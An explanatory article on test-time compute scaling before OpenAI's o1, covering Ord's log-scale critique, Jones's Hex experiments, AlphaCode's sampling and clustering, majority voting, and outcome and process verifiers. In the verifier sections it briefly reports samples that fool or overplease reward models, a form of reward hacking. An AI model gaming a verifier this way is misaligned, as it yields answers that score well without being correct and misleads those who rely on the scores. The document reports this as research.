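# Test-time scaling before o1: board games, AlphaCode, self-consistency and verifiers

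## What o1 claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training compute is the computation used to build the model. Test-time compute, often called inference compute, is the computation the finished model uses to answer one question, or that a game-playing program uses to choose one move. Test-time scaling means increasing test-time compute to get better answers. It became a central topic in AI research after 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers.

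OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. Both charts count only one answer per problem. Accuracy rises in a nearly straight line with training compute in the left-hand chart and with test-time compute in the right-hand chart.

In the left-hand chart, OpenAI's "train-time compute" refers to reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The label is easy to misread because "scaling" had for years mostly meant pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling reinforcement learning "differ substantially" from those of pretraining. The chart therefore doesn't show how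 much a larger pretraining run would have improved the model.

OpenAI also left the numbers off both compute axes. It later published a version with relative values, from which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, worked out that each chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, extra test-time compute raises o1's exam score from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to 66%. Because the reinforcement-learning line is about half as steep, Ord reckons that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

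### Reading a logarithmic axis

The compute axes here are logarithmic, so a straight line means that accuracy rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, rather than with each extra unit of compute as on an ordinary chart. Researchers call this pattern log-linear. The test-time slope is about 30 points per tenfold increase in compute. If 20% accuracy costs one dollar per question, then 50% costs ten dollars and 80% costs a hundred. Each further percentage point raises the cost by about 8%, compounded.

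Ord had pressed this point in January 2025 in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, because he thought many people were getting excited over a misreading. He wrote that exponentially growing compute is "the characteristic signature of brute force", of trying the most basic approach again and again. He did not call o1 brute force. Refined methods can also need exponentially more compute, and he guessed that o1 did better than mere repetition. But the chart could not show whether it did, since asking an ordinary model the same question thousands of times gives lines of much the same shape.

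No score can exceed 100%, so over a wide enough range of compute the curve is an S, and the straight line is only its middle section. Ord judges progress by how a method changes this curve. A method that only shifts the S to the left achieves the same results with less compute, by a constant factor. He considers it more impressive to make the S steeper or have it level off at a higher score. Telling these improvements apart requires plotting two methods over overlapping ranges of compute, but OpenAI's charts showed only o1.

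Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, asked for something similar in a 2026 interview, which The Transcript Desk printed in *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*. He argued that a single benchmark score per model had stopped making sense once people could get better results by prompting a model to reason in writing, and that scores for reasoning tasks should be plotted against compute or cost.

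### Ways to spend compute on one question

*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model performs two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), plus an amount that grows with the length of the text so far. (This is a different Brown from OpenAI's.) A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 16 trillion for an answer of a thousand tokens. Ten times that compute can produce one answer of about ten thousand tokens or ten separate answers of a thousand.

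The single long answer uses sequential test-time compute, because every token depends on the ones before it, while the ten separate answers use parallel test-time compute. Noam Brown writes in *RL for LLMs*, his slides for a 2026 Stanford lecture, that a long sequence eventually keeps the user waiting, while parallel methods finish sooner but gain less from the same compute.

Most of a long answer is usually a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues proposed it as a way of prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put a few solved problems into the prompt, each with its intermediate steps, and the model then wrote out steps for the new problem. With eight such examples and no change to the model itself, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM set a new record on a benchmark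 of school word problems. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) points to a forerunner, the "scratchpads" with which Nye and colleagues had models write down intermediate computations, mainly for programs.

Prompting gives poor control over how much a model thinks. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on how o1 might work, notes that chat models tended to fall into loops and invent facts when they generated very long texts. OpenAI trained o1 to use a long chain of thought productively.

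The parallel route relies on randomness in how language models generate answers. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the possible next tokens, and the software randomly picks one using those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different answers. Each complete answer generated this way is called a sample.

Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p on each try. It fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails k independent tries in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of k samples is correct is therefore:

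1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample independently has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is about 10% with ten samples and about 63% with a hundred. The average of this chance over all the problems in a benchmark is called coverage, or pass@k. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. When k = 1, coverage is the same as accuracy, which is why OpenAI labelled its charts "pass@1".

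In practice p is unknown, so Bradley Brown and colleagues draw a larger number of samples, N, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k samples picked at random from the N would include a correct one. That chance is 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If one of 100 samples is correct, the estimate for k = 10 is exactly 10%.

Problems also differ in difficulty, and this changes the shape of the curve a good deal. Imagine a benchmark with four groups of problems, equal in size, which a model solves on 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of its tries:

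| Samples per problem | One problem with p = 1% | The whole imaginary benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% |

The single problem goes from nearly hopeless to nearly certain between ten samples and a thousand. From ten samples on, the benchmark score rises 23 to 25 points with every tenfold increase, because each increase makes a harder group of problems likely to be solved. Repeated sampling alone produces this log-linear curve. Real benchmarks have a messier spread of difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies the general case of how chances of success on single problems combine into the regular curves that researchers measure across whole benchmarks.

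Coverage overstates how useful a model is, though, because it counts a problem as solved even when 99 of 100 samples are wrong. A user who wants one answer still has to find the right one. Selection means picking the answer to submit without knowing which samples are correct. Software can sometimes check the samples, as when a test suite runs code or a proof checker verifies a proof, but a mathematics question that asks for a number comes with no such tool.

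Majority vote, also called self-consistency or consensus, is the simplest substitute. It draws many samples and submits the most common final answer. This works only if the right answer is more common than any other, which is a much stronger requirement than appearing at least once. In the earlier problem with p = 1%, suppose the model gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. A hundred samples will probably include the right answer, but the vote will almost certainly choose a wrong one, and drawing more samples makes that even more likely.

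A verifier can do better in principle. It is a second trained model, or a retrained copy of the first, that scores how likely an answer is to be correct. Best-of-n means drawing n samples and submitting the one with the highest score. This can pick out a correct answer that turned up only once in a hundred samples, as long as the verifier scores none of the 99 wrong ones higher. An outcome reward model is a verifier that learns only from whether final answers were right, while a process reward model scores each step of a solution.

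The o1 announcement includes results from both kinds of selection. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% after re-ranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function.

### A new dimension, or a known trade-off

Noam Brown was asking for something like o1 well before he worked on it. In February 2023 he was at FAIR, a Meta research lab, and had already built a program that beat top professionals at poker. On the Imbue podcast episode *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he observed that researchers were scaling up the training of language models while the computation used to run them stayed fixed. Poker and Go programs had ways to use extra computation during play, but these were "always relatively domain specific". He thought a "truly general way" of doing it would make a lot possible.

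Soon after o1's launch, Noam Brown discussed it alongside two colleagues in the Sequoia Capital interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than the best humans when it had to move instantly. It used that time for Monte Carlo tree search, which explores how a game might continue and works for Go but not for poker. o1's method of thinking for longer carries over from one domain to another. Brown called the result a "different dimension for scaling" that was "so far pretty untapped", and Akkaya spoke of a paradigm shift. Brown also acknowledged that returns diminish as the model thinks for longer.

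Brown takes the same position in the 2026 slides, which present reasoning models as "A New Dimension for Scaling" but also cover the precedents, starting with search in poker and Go. Brown then asks whether language models have any general way to scale inference compute. The slides list prompted chains of thought as a partial answer, followed by majority voting, which Brown says flattens out before 100 samples, and then o1. On this reading, the claim that o1 was new rests on its use of a general method that works in language models, and o1 need not have been the first system to trade compute for accuracy.

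Others found the same charts familiar. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern has repeatedly recommended Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) as a starting point for learning about inference scaling. The paper measured, among other things, how far search during play can replace training in the board game Hex. Gwern argued in January 2025 that search in games improves a program's play immediately, but the gains then level off and only a better model helps. On this view, language models were starting the same cycle as game-playing programs, in which search finds good moves and the model is then trained on them. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data for the next one. Phillip Isola (2024) added a lecture on the subject to his MIT course in autumn 2024 because it had suddenly become popular, but he told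 students that its ideas were "very old".

Ord supports continuity more hesitantly. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), he wrote that the shift "may be a continuation of the previous paradigm" in some ways. Jones's results and a later analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson suggested that ten times the inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute. Ord therefore counted each order of magnitude of inference compute as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, as a rule of thumb. A hundredfold increase at test time would then be worth about 25 times the pretraining compute. But he warned that treating the two as interchangeable may be a mistake. A developer pays for pretraining once, whereas extra inference adds to the cost of every question that gets it, and some tasks benefit far more than others.

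In December 2024, Alex Irpan, an AI safety researcher, described being drawn to both readings. He had read Jones's paper when it came out. The paper found that in Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute could be exchanged for about fifteen times the test-time compute. Irpan liked it but "proceeded to not fully roll out the implications". He notes that Noam Brown of OpenAI discussed the paper in a talk in May 2024, four months before o1's launch. Still, Irpan calls the paradigm of more test-time compute new. He also quotes Brown as saying that the earlier work in poker looks obvious in retrospect, but that at the time "it was not obvious this would work so well".

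## Trading training compute for test-time compute: Hex and AlphaCode

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (April 2021), Andy Jones wanted to know whether experiments on small boards, which take little compute, could predict how much compute it would take to master larger ones. He chose Hex because its rules are simple and its board can be any size. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The result that Irpan liked was a late addition, made after Jared Kaplan, who had worked on scaling laws for language models, suggested measuring how far search during play could replace training.

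### How AlphaZero uses a network and a search

Jones's programs used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game purely through self-play. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. According to Ord's Forethought essay, given a position, the network in AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, produces a probability for each available move and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning.

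The search then builds a tree of moves and replies. In each round it follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. It adds one new position, called a node, at the end of that line and uses the network's estimate for the node to update the average of every move leading to it. Promising moves get more visits, and the program uses the visit counts to choose its move. The chance of playing a move is proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature setting (Neumann and Gros, 2024, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*). If three moves have 40, 16 and 8 visits, the program plays the first 62.5% of the time at T = 1 and always at T = 0.

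A network plays better with search than without it, and AlphaZero uses this in training. The program plays against itself using search, and the network learns to predict both the moves that search selects and the winner of each game. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger.

### What Jones measured

Jones rated the programs with the Elo system from human chess, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. Under the standard formula, a player rated D points above an opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 67% at 120 points and 91% at 400. Jones set the zero point at perfect play, using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Elo ratings can mislead when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so Jones also tested every program against a single strong opponent and got noisier curves of much the same shape.

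The experiment covered boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and about 200 models, from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024. During training, the search used 64 nodes per move. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models as they trained and had the snapshots play about 700 million games against each other. The whole experiment took about 600 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards. In the range between random and perfect play, the best agents gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute.

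To answer Kaplan's question, Jones took snapshots of agents trained on the 9×9 board and had them play again with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. Each snapshot's strength rose along an S-shaped curve as the search grew. Comparing snapshots showed that using 10 times more training compute reduced the test-time compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, down to a floor of one node.

Suppose an agent needs 450 nodes per move to reach a certain rating, and every node takes the same compute. With ten times the training compute, it would need only 30 nodes for that rating, and with a hundred times, 2 nodes. Another tenfold increase can't cut the search fifteenfold again, because the minimum is one node, where the network's first guess decides the move. If the rate held throughout, searching 512 nodes instead of 1 would raise the rating as much as using about 200 times the training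 compute.

The exchange surprised Jones, who had thought of test-time compute as much "cheaper" than training compute. A single search does use far less compute than a training run. A network that can play perfectly on the 9×9 board needs about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position, so a 64-node search takes about 32 million. Training runs on that board could use up to 10^17 operations, as many as three billion such searches. Jones's explanation for the exchange is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

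### Two-thirds, and a game of random numbers

The 500-point slope means that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute wins roughly two-thirds of the time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out to Jones that a much simpler game has the same property. One player draws n random numbers, the other draws 2n from the same distribution, and whoever holds the highest number wins. Each of the 3n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, and the second player holds 2n of them, so that player wins with probability 2n/3n, or 2/3. A player with r times as many draws as the opponent wins with probability r/(r + 1).

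This toy game is best-of-n with a perfect verifier. Jones speculated that Hex might work similarly, with each agent having a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, but considered the match only "serendipity" on the evidence so far. The match is also inexact, because ten times the draws gives odds of 10 to 1, or 400 Elo points, whereas Jones measured 500 for ten times the compute. At that slope, an agent with twice the compute wins about 70% of games. The slope is for training compute, with search fixed at 64 nodes, so the toy game at most illustrates the effect of training.

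Hex is a favourable case for search because its rules are exact. The program can compute the position after any series of moves without error and determine with certainty who has won at the end. A language model working through a mathematics problem has no comparable way to determine where a line of reasoning leads. Jones's networks were also trained with search from the beginning, so the result doesn't show how much search would add to a network trained without it.

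Not all board games behave like Hex. Neumann and Gros studied AlphaZero agents on four games, always with 300 search steps per move. In Connect Four and Pentago, strength rose steadily with network size. In Checkers and Oware, networks improved up to a certain size and then got worse. These two games tend to reach a fairly small set of late positions, and the larger networks seem to have learned those at the expense of the early positions, which matter more.

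### AlphaCode: a million programs, ten submissions

DeepMind's AlphaCode, from February 2022, used test-time compute to sample from a language model instead of searching a game tree. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) applied it to programming contests on the website Codeforces. A contest problem is several paragraphs of prose with one or two example inputs and their correct outputs, and the site judges each submitted program on hidden tests. For each problem, AlphaCode could draw up to a million samples and choose ten to submit.

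A million samples are of little use if most are near-copies, so the researchers varied the prompt. During training, each problem came with a difficulty rating and tags naming the techniques involved, such as "greedy". These labels aren't known for a new problem, so the researchers filled them in at random. They also requested half the programs in Python and half in C++, and sampled at a fairly high temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common.

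The software then ran every program on the examples in the problem statement and threw out those that failed. This removed about 99% of the programs. For about one problem in ten, no programs passed, but for many others, tens of thousands did.

Choosing ten of those at random would waste submissions on programs that differ only in wording. Li and colleagues trained another model to write new test inputs, ran the surviving programs on them, and grouped together the programs whose outputs all agreed. They could do this without knowing the correct outputs, and even though some of the inputs were invalid. AlphaCode submitted one program from the largest cluster, then one from the next largest, and so on until it had submitted ten. This order worked best, perhaps because correct programs behave alike while programs can be wrong in many ways. The method is similar to a majority vote over text answers,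 but it compares what programs do instead of their text.

These are the shares of validation problems solved within ten submissions by models of 9 billion and 41 billion parameters:

| Samples per problem | 9B | 41B | 41B with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 22.6% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1 million | 30.1% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

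With clustering, the first two tenfold increases added 5.2 and 5.6 points, and the last added 2.4. Li and colleagues describe the curves as approximately log-linear, bending down slightly at the end when only ten programs can be submitted. The validation set has 117 problems, so the last gain is about three problems. With clustering, 100,000 samples did as well as a million without it. Even with clustering, coverage stayed far above the share of problems AlphaCode could solve in ten submissions. Without filtering, extra samples did not raise the score, because ten random picks from a larger pool are no better than ten from a smaller one.

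The test suites accepted some programs that were wrong or too slow, so these percentages are too high. On Codeforces, where judging was stricter, AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3% of participants over ten recent contests.

### Why better models gain more from sampling

The two models in the table score the same at 1,000 samples. Beyond that, the 9B model gains an average of 4.4 points and the 41B model 5.0 points for each tenfold increase in samples. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern across their range of models, with better models gaining more from each increase.

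The imaginary benchmark in the previous section suggests that this is because the slope depends on how many problems lie in the next band of difficulty. Many problems are so hard for a weak model that it is very unlikely to solve them with any realistic number of samples. A better model brings some of those into range. The filter results fit this account. Given a million samples per problem, AlphaCode's smallest model, with 300 million parameters, found a program that passed the examples on 82% of problems, and the 41B model did so on 92%.

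A small difference in slope makes a large difference in the number of samples needed. Suppose two models start at 10% with one sample. If the first gains 4 points per tenfold increase in samples, it needs 100,000 samples to reach 30% and ten billion to reach 50%. If the second gains 5 points, it needs 10,000 and 100 million. Li and colleagues therefore recommend improving the model to counter the "exponential explosion" in samples.

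But a larger model also uses more compute per sample. Li and colleagues found that small models do best on a small sampling budget, because they can draw more programs for the same compute, and that larger models overtake them as the budget grows. By interpolation, the 41B model needed about a third of a million samples to match the 9B model's score with a million. Going by parameter count, each 41B sample takes nearly five times as much compute, so even at a million samples the 9B model reached that score with less compute. The 41B model was also undertrained, because the researchers had stopped its run early for lack of compute. Solve rates also rose log-linearly with training compute, and Li and colleagues call the division of compute between training and sampling an interesting trade-off but don't propose a particular split.

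### Exchange rates

Villalobos and Atkinson, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2023, put numbers on such trades across several techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints their estimates in orders of magnitude. Converted into multiples, the ones that matter here are:

| Technique | Most training compute it can replace | Extra test-time compute needed |
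|---|---|---|
| Tree search in games | 40 times | 40 times |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 10 times | 28 times |

Checking is easy when, for example, software can run a program against a full set of tests. It is harder in a situation like AlphaCode's, where the real tests are hidden and submissions are limited. Easy checking allows much more training compute to be traded for sampling, though not at a better rate, since each tenfold saving in training still requires a hundredfold increase in sampling. In games, the possible trade shrinks to nothing as a model approaches perfect play. Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figures for chain of thought. At that time a prompt either asked for written reasoning or didn't, so the amount of reasoning couldn't be adjusted gradually.

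Epoch AI concluded that developers should use similar amounts of compute for training and for running the model, as long as one can still be traded for the other. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running the model, and a tenfold increase in one can replace a tenfold increase in the other. Using 10 units for each gives users the same quality with a total of 20 instead of 101. If β orders of magnitude of training compute trade for α of test-time compute, the total is lowest when a share α/(α + β) goes to training. That share is 54% at Jones's rate, where a tenfold increase in training compute replaces a fifteenfold increase in test-time compute, and 59% at the rate for resource-intensive checking.

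### Snell and colleagues: it depends on the question

Much of Villalobos and Atkinson's work on language models assumed that the correct answer was available for checking. Snell, Lee and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, published in August 2024, a month before o1. They gave Google's PaLM 2-S* model 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty for the model, based on how often it solved each one in 2,048 tries.

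In one of their methods, which was sequential, the researchers fine-tuned the model to read up to four of its earlier attempts and write a better one. Accuracy rose with each revision on average, but the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers needed a vote or a verifier to choose among the attempts. Putting all the compute into one chain of revisions worked best on easy questions, while harder ones needed several chains in parallel, presumably because starting over helps more than revising when the approach is wrong.

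The other method was beam search with a process reward model. The language model writes several versions of the next step, the reward model scores them, and the search continues from only the best ones. This beat best-of-n on fairly hard questions, but more search made the results worse on easy ones, apparently because it found solutions that the reward model scored too highly, some of them padded with repetitive steps. No method made much progress on the hardest questions. By choosing the method according to difficulty, Snell and colleagues roughly matched or beat best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, excluding the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty.

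They then compared the model with one about 14 times larger, at equal total compute. Take a model with N parameters that trains on D_pre tokens and generates D_inf tokens over its working life. Training takes about 6 × N × D_pre operations and generation about 2 × N × D_inf. Making the model M times larger multiplies both bills by M. If the developer keeps the small model and spends the whole difference at test time, its test-time compute can grow by a factor of:

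M + 3 × (D_pre / D_inf) × (M − 1)

For M = 14, a model that generates 0.16 tokens for every training token can use about 258 times its usual compute per question. The factor falls to 63 at 0.79 tokens and to 16 at 22 tokens, because the compute saved on training is divided among more questions.

The conference version, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (2025), also counts the compute used to run the verifier. With revisions, the small model's relative accuracy was 21.6% ahead of the large one's under light use on easy questions, but 37.2% behind under heavy use on hard questions. With search against the verifier, it was 19.1% ahead and 52.9% behind under the same conditions. The large model had only one attempt at each question, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do with extra test-time compute.

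Snell and colleagues concluded that test-time and pretraining compute are not exchangeable one for one. Test-time compute can replace pretraining on questions that the model sometimes gets right, but more pretraining is probably more effective for questions beyond its abilities. The exchange rate therefore seems to vary with difficulty, so an average like Jones's fifteen for ten is a poor guide to any particular question.

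Later work with open models has supported the finding that the best strategy depends on a problem's difficulty. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model can beat a 405-billion-parameter one on 500 MATH problems with the right strategy, which depends on the model, the verifier and the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared eight open models on four reasoning datasets and found no strategy that was always best.

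The ratio Jones found in Hex has nevertheless held up as an average. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked at scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 operations reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while those trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, almost exactly Jones's ratio. The models come from many developers and differ in more than training compute, so the agreement may be partly coincidental.

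Ruiloba Portilla also compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute. It gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier benchmark.

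## Choosing one answer from many: majority votes, verifiers and repeated sampling

AlphaCode could filter its programs by running them, but solutions to math word problems can't be checked that way. In October 2021, four months before AlphaCode, OpenAI researchers trained a model to pick out correct solutions. They expected this to work because judging a solution is generally easier than writing one (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). Noam Brown calls this difference a "generator verifier gap" in the Sequoia Capital interview. The gap is wide for a Sudoku puzzle, since anyone can check a finished grid, but it disappears for a question like the capital of Bhutan, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

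### Training a verifier

Cobbe and colleagues first had people write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all, but language models often made a mistake in one step and had no way to correct it. Accuracy rose only slowly as the fine-tuned models got larger. If the trend they measured continued, a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to score 80%.

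Their alternative starts with a generator, a model fine-tuned on the 7,500 training problems. The generator writes 100 solutions to each problem, and software labels each solution right or wrong by its final answer. A separate model, the verifier, learns to predict those labels. For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions, and the system picks the one that this outcome reward model scores highest (best-of-n). The training labels are imperfect because a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

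The researchers stopped training the generator after two passes through the data. Further passes kept improving its single best answer, but its samples became more alike, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 100 samples fell.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the verifier helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Going by parameter count, though, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes about seven times as much compute as writing one answer with the large model.

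The subsection "Test Time Compute" reports that accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then fell, which the researchers attributed to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The coverage formula shows how this can happen, since it also applies to the verifier's mistakes. If one solution in a thousand is wrong but gets a near-perfect score, a batch of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing such a solution, and a batch of 3,200 has a 96% chance.

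The same subsection combines ranking with voting. The verifier ranks the solutions, and a vote among the top few decides the final answer, which gives a single overrated solution less influence. A vote among the top three to five worked best with 100 solutions, and a vote among about the top 30 worked best with 3,200.

### Voting without a verifier

In March 2022, Google researchers showed that voting could work well without any verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reasoned that a hard problem usually has several correct routes, all leading to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Their method is a plain majority vote among m samples, each with its own chain of thought. If the final answers are a₁ to aₘ, it submits:

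argmax over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i gave the answer a, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of votes for a, and "argmax" means the answer with the most votes.

The researchers drew 40 samples per question and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared this with a single answer from the same model and prompt, produced by always taking the likeliest next token. On GSM8K, the gains were larger for the stronger models:

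| Model | One answer | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The best earlier GSM8K score that Wang and colleagues list is 55%, from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a verifier of the same size. The PaLM model they used with voting is about three times as large, so we can't conclude from these scores that voting beats a verifier. But voting needed no extra training or labels.

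Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each solution by the probability the model assigned to it. With an adjustment for length, PaLM scored 74.1%, about the same as with a plain vote, because the model assigned almost equal probabilities to right and wrong solutions. Agreement among the samples was more informative, since accuracy was higher on questions where more of them gave the winning answer.

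Self-consistency needs answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Most of the gain comes from the first five or ten samples, so Wang and colleagues suggest starting with that many.

Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time. If its other answers are spread over seven wrong values at 10% each, 40 samples will contain about 12 votes for the right answer and 4 for each wrong one, so a majority vote will usually pick the right answer. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, it will get about 16 votes to the right answer's 12. The vote will then be right only about one time in five, which is worse than the 30% for a single sample. With 400 samples, the chance of a correct vote drops below 1%.

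Coverage is the same in both cases, since ten samples include at least one correct answer 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10). But as the number of samples grows, the voting score settles at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports an extreme real case. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was sampled 200 times on an AIME problem that asks how many triples of whole numbers satisfy two equations. The right answer, 601, appeared once, while "1" appeared 124 times. Across the 15 problems of that exam, a vote among 10,000 samples did no better than a vote among 50.

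### Labelling every step

An outcome label shows that a solution is wrong but not where the error is. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so outcome labels on them give a verifier little new information. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, May 2023) tested a more informative kind of label. People read solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, written by a model based on GPT-4, and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

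Because this work was expensive, the researchers mainly showed people solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. The model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each of these solutions.

The trained process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these estimates is the solution's score. Ten steps at 98% give a score of 82%. If one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to 8%, so a single bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. Multiplying also slightly favors shorter solutions.

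On 500 held-out MATH problems, the process reward model reached 78.2% by choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number rose. The outcome reward model was only slightly better than voting. Lightman and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 100 samples per question on exams too recent to have been in GPT-4's training data:

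| Exam | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All 234 questions | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

Voting beat the outcome reward model on all three AP exams, which test school subjects, but did much worse than the model on the AMC, a mathematics competition. This is probably because the most common answer is less often right on competition problems.

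The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the large experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of people to label them. The models trained on step labels still performed clearly better. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two kinds of label on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute that result to the study's smaller amount of step-level data.

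The decline that Cobbe and colleagues had seen reappeared on the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, where the outcome reward model did slightly worse as samples increased but the process reward model did not. The process reward model picked out a correct solution to a trigonometry problem that the generator solved on only 0.1% of its tries. It still made mistakes, such as accepting a probability solution that missed half the favourable cases.

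OpenAI lists Lightman, Cobbe, Kosaraju and Jason Wei, a co-author of the self-consistency paper, among the "foundational contributors" to o1. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Lightman said he had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI getting models to solve mathematics problems, including with "various different bespoke systems".

### Coverage up to 10,000 samples

*Large Language Monkeys*, from July 2024, measured how often repeated sampling produces a correct answer separately from how often a method selects it. Bradley Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming. Even very weak models eventually produced many correct answers. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample, but with 10,000 samples it produced at least one correct answer for 57% of them. No Pythia model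 solved any of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 samples.

The best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software. A model has to edit the code so that the project's tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of these issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

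Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula often describes how coverage c grows with the number of samples k:

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the benchmark, and both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. With one sample, coverage is exp(a). Each tenfold increase in samples then multiplies the logarithm of coverage by 10^b.

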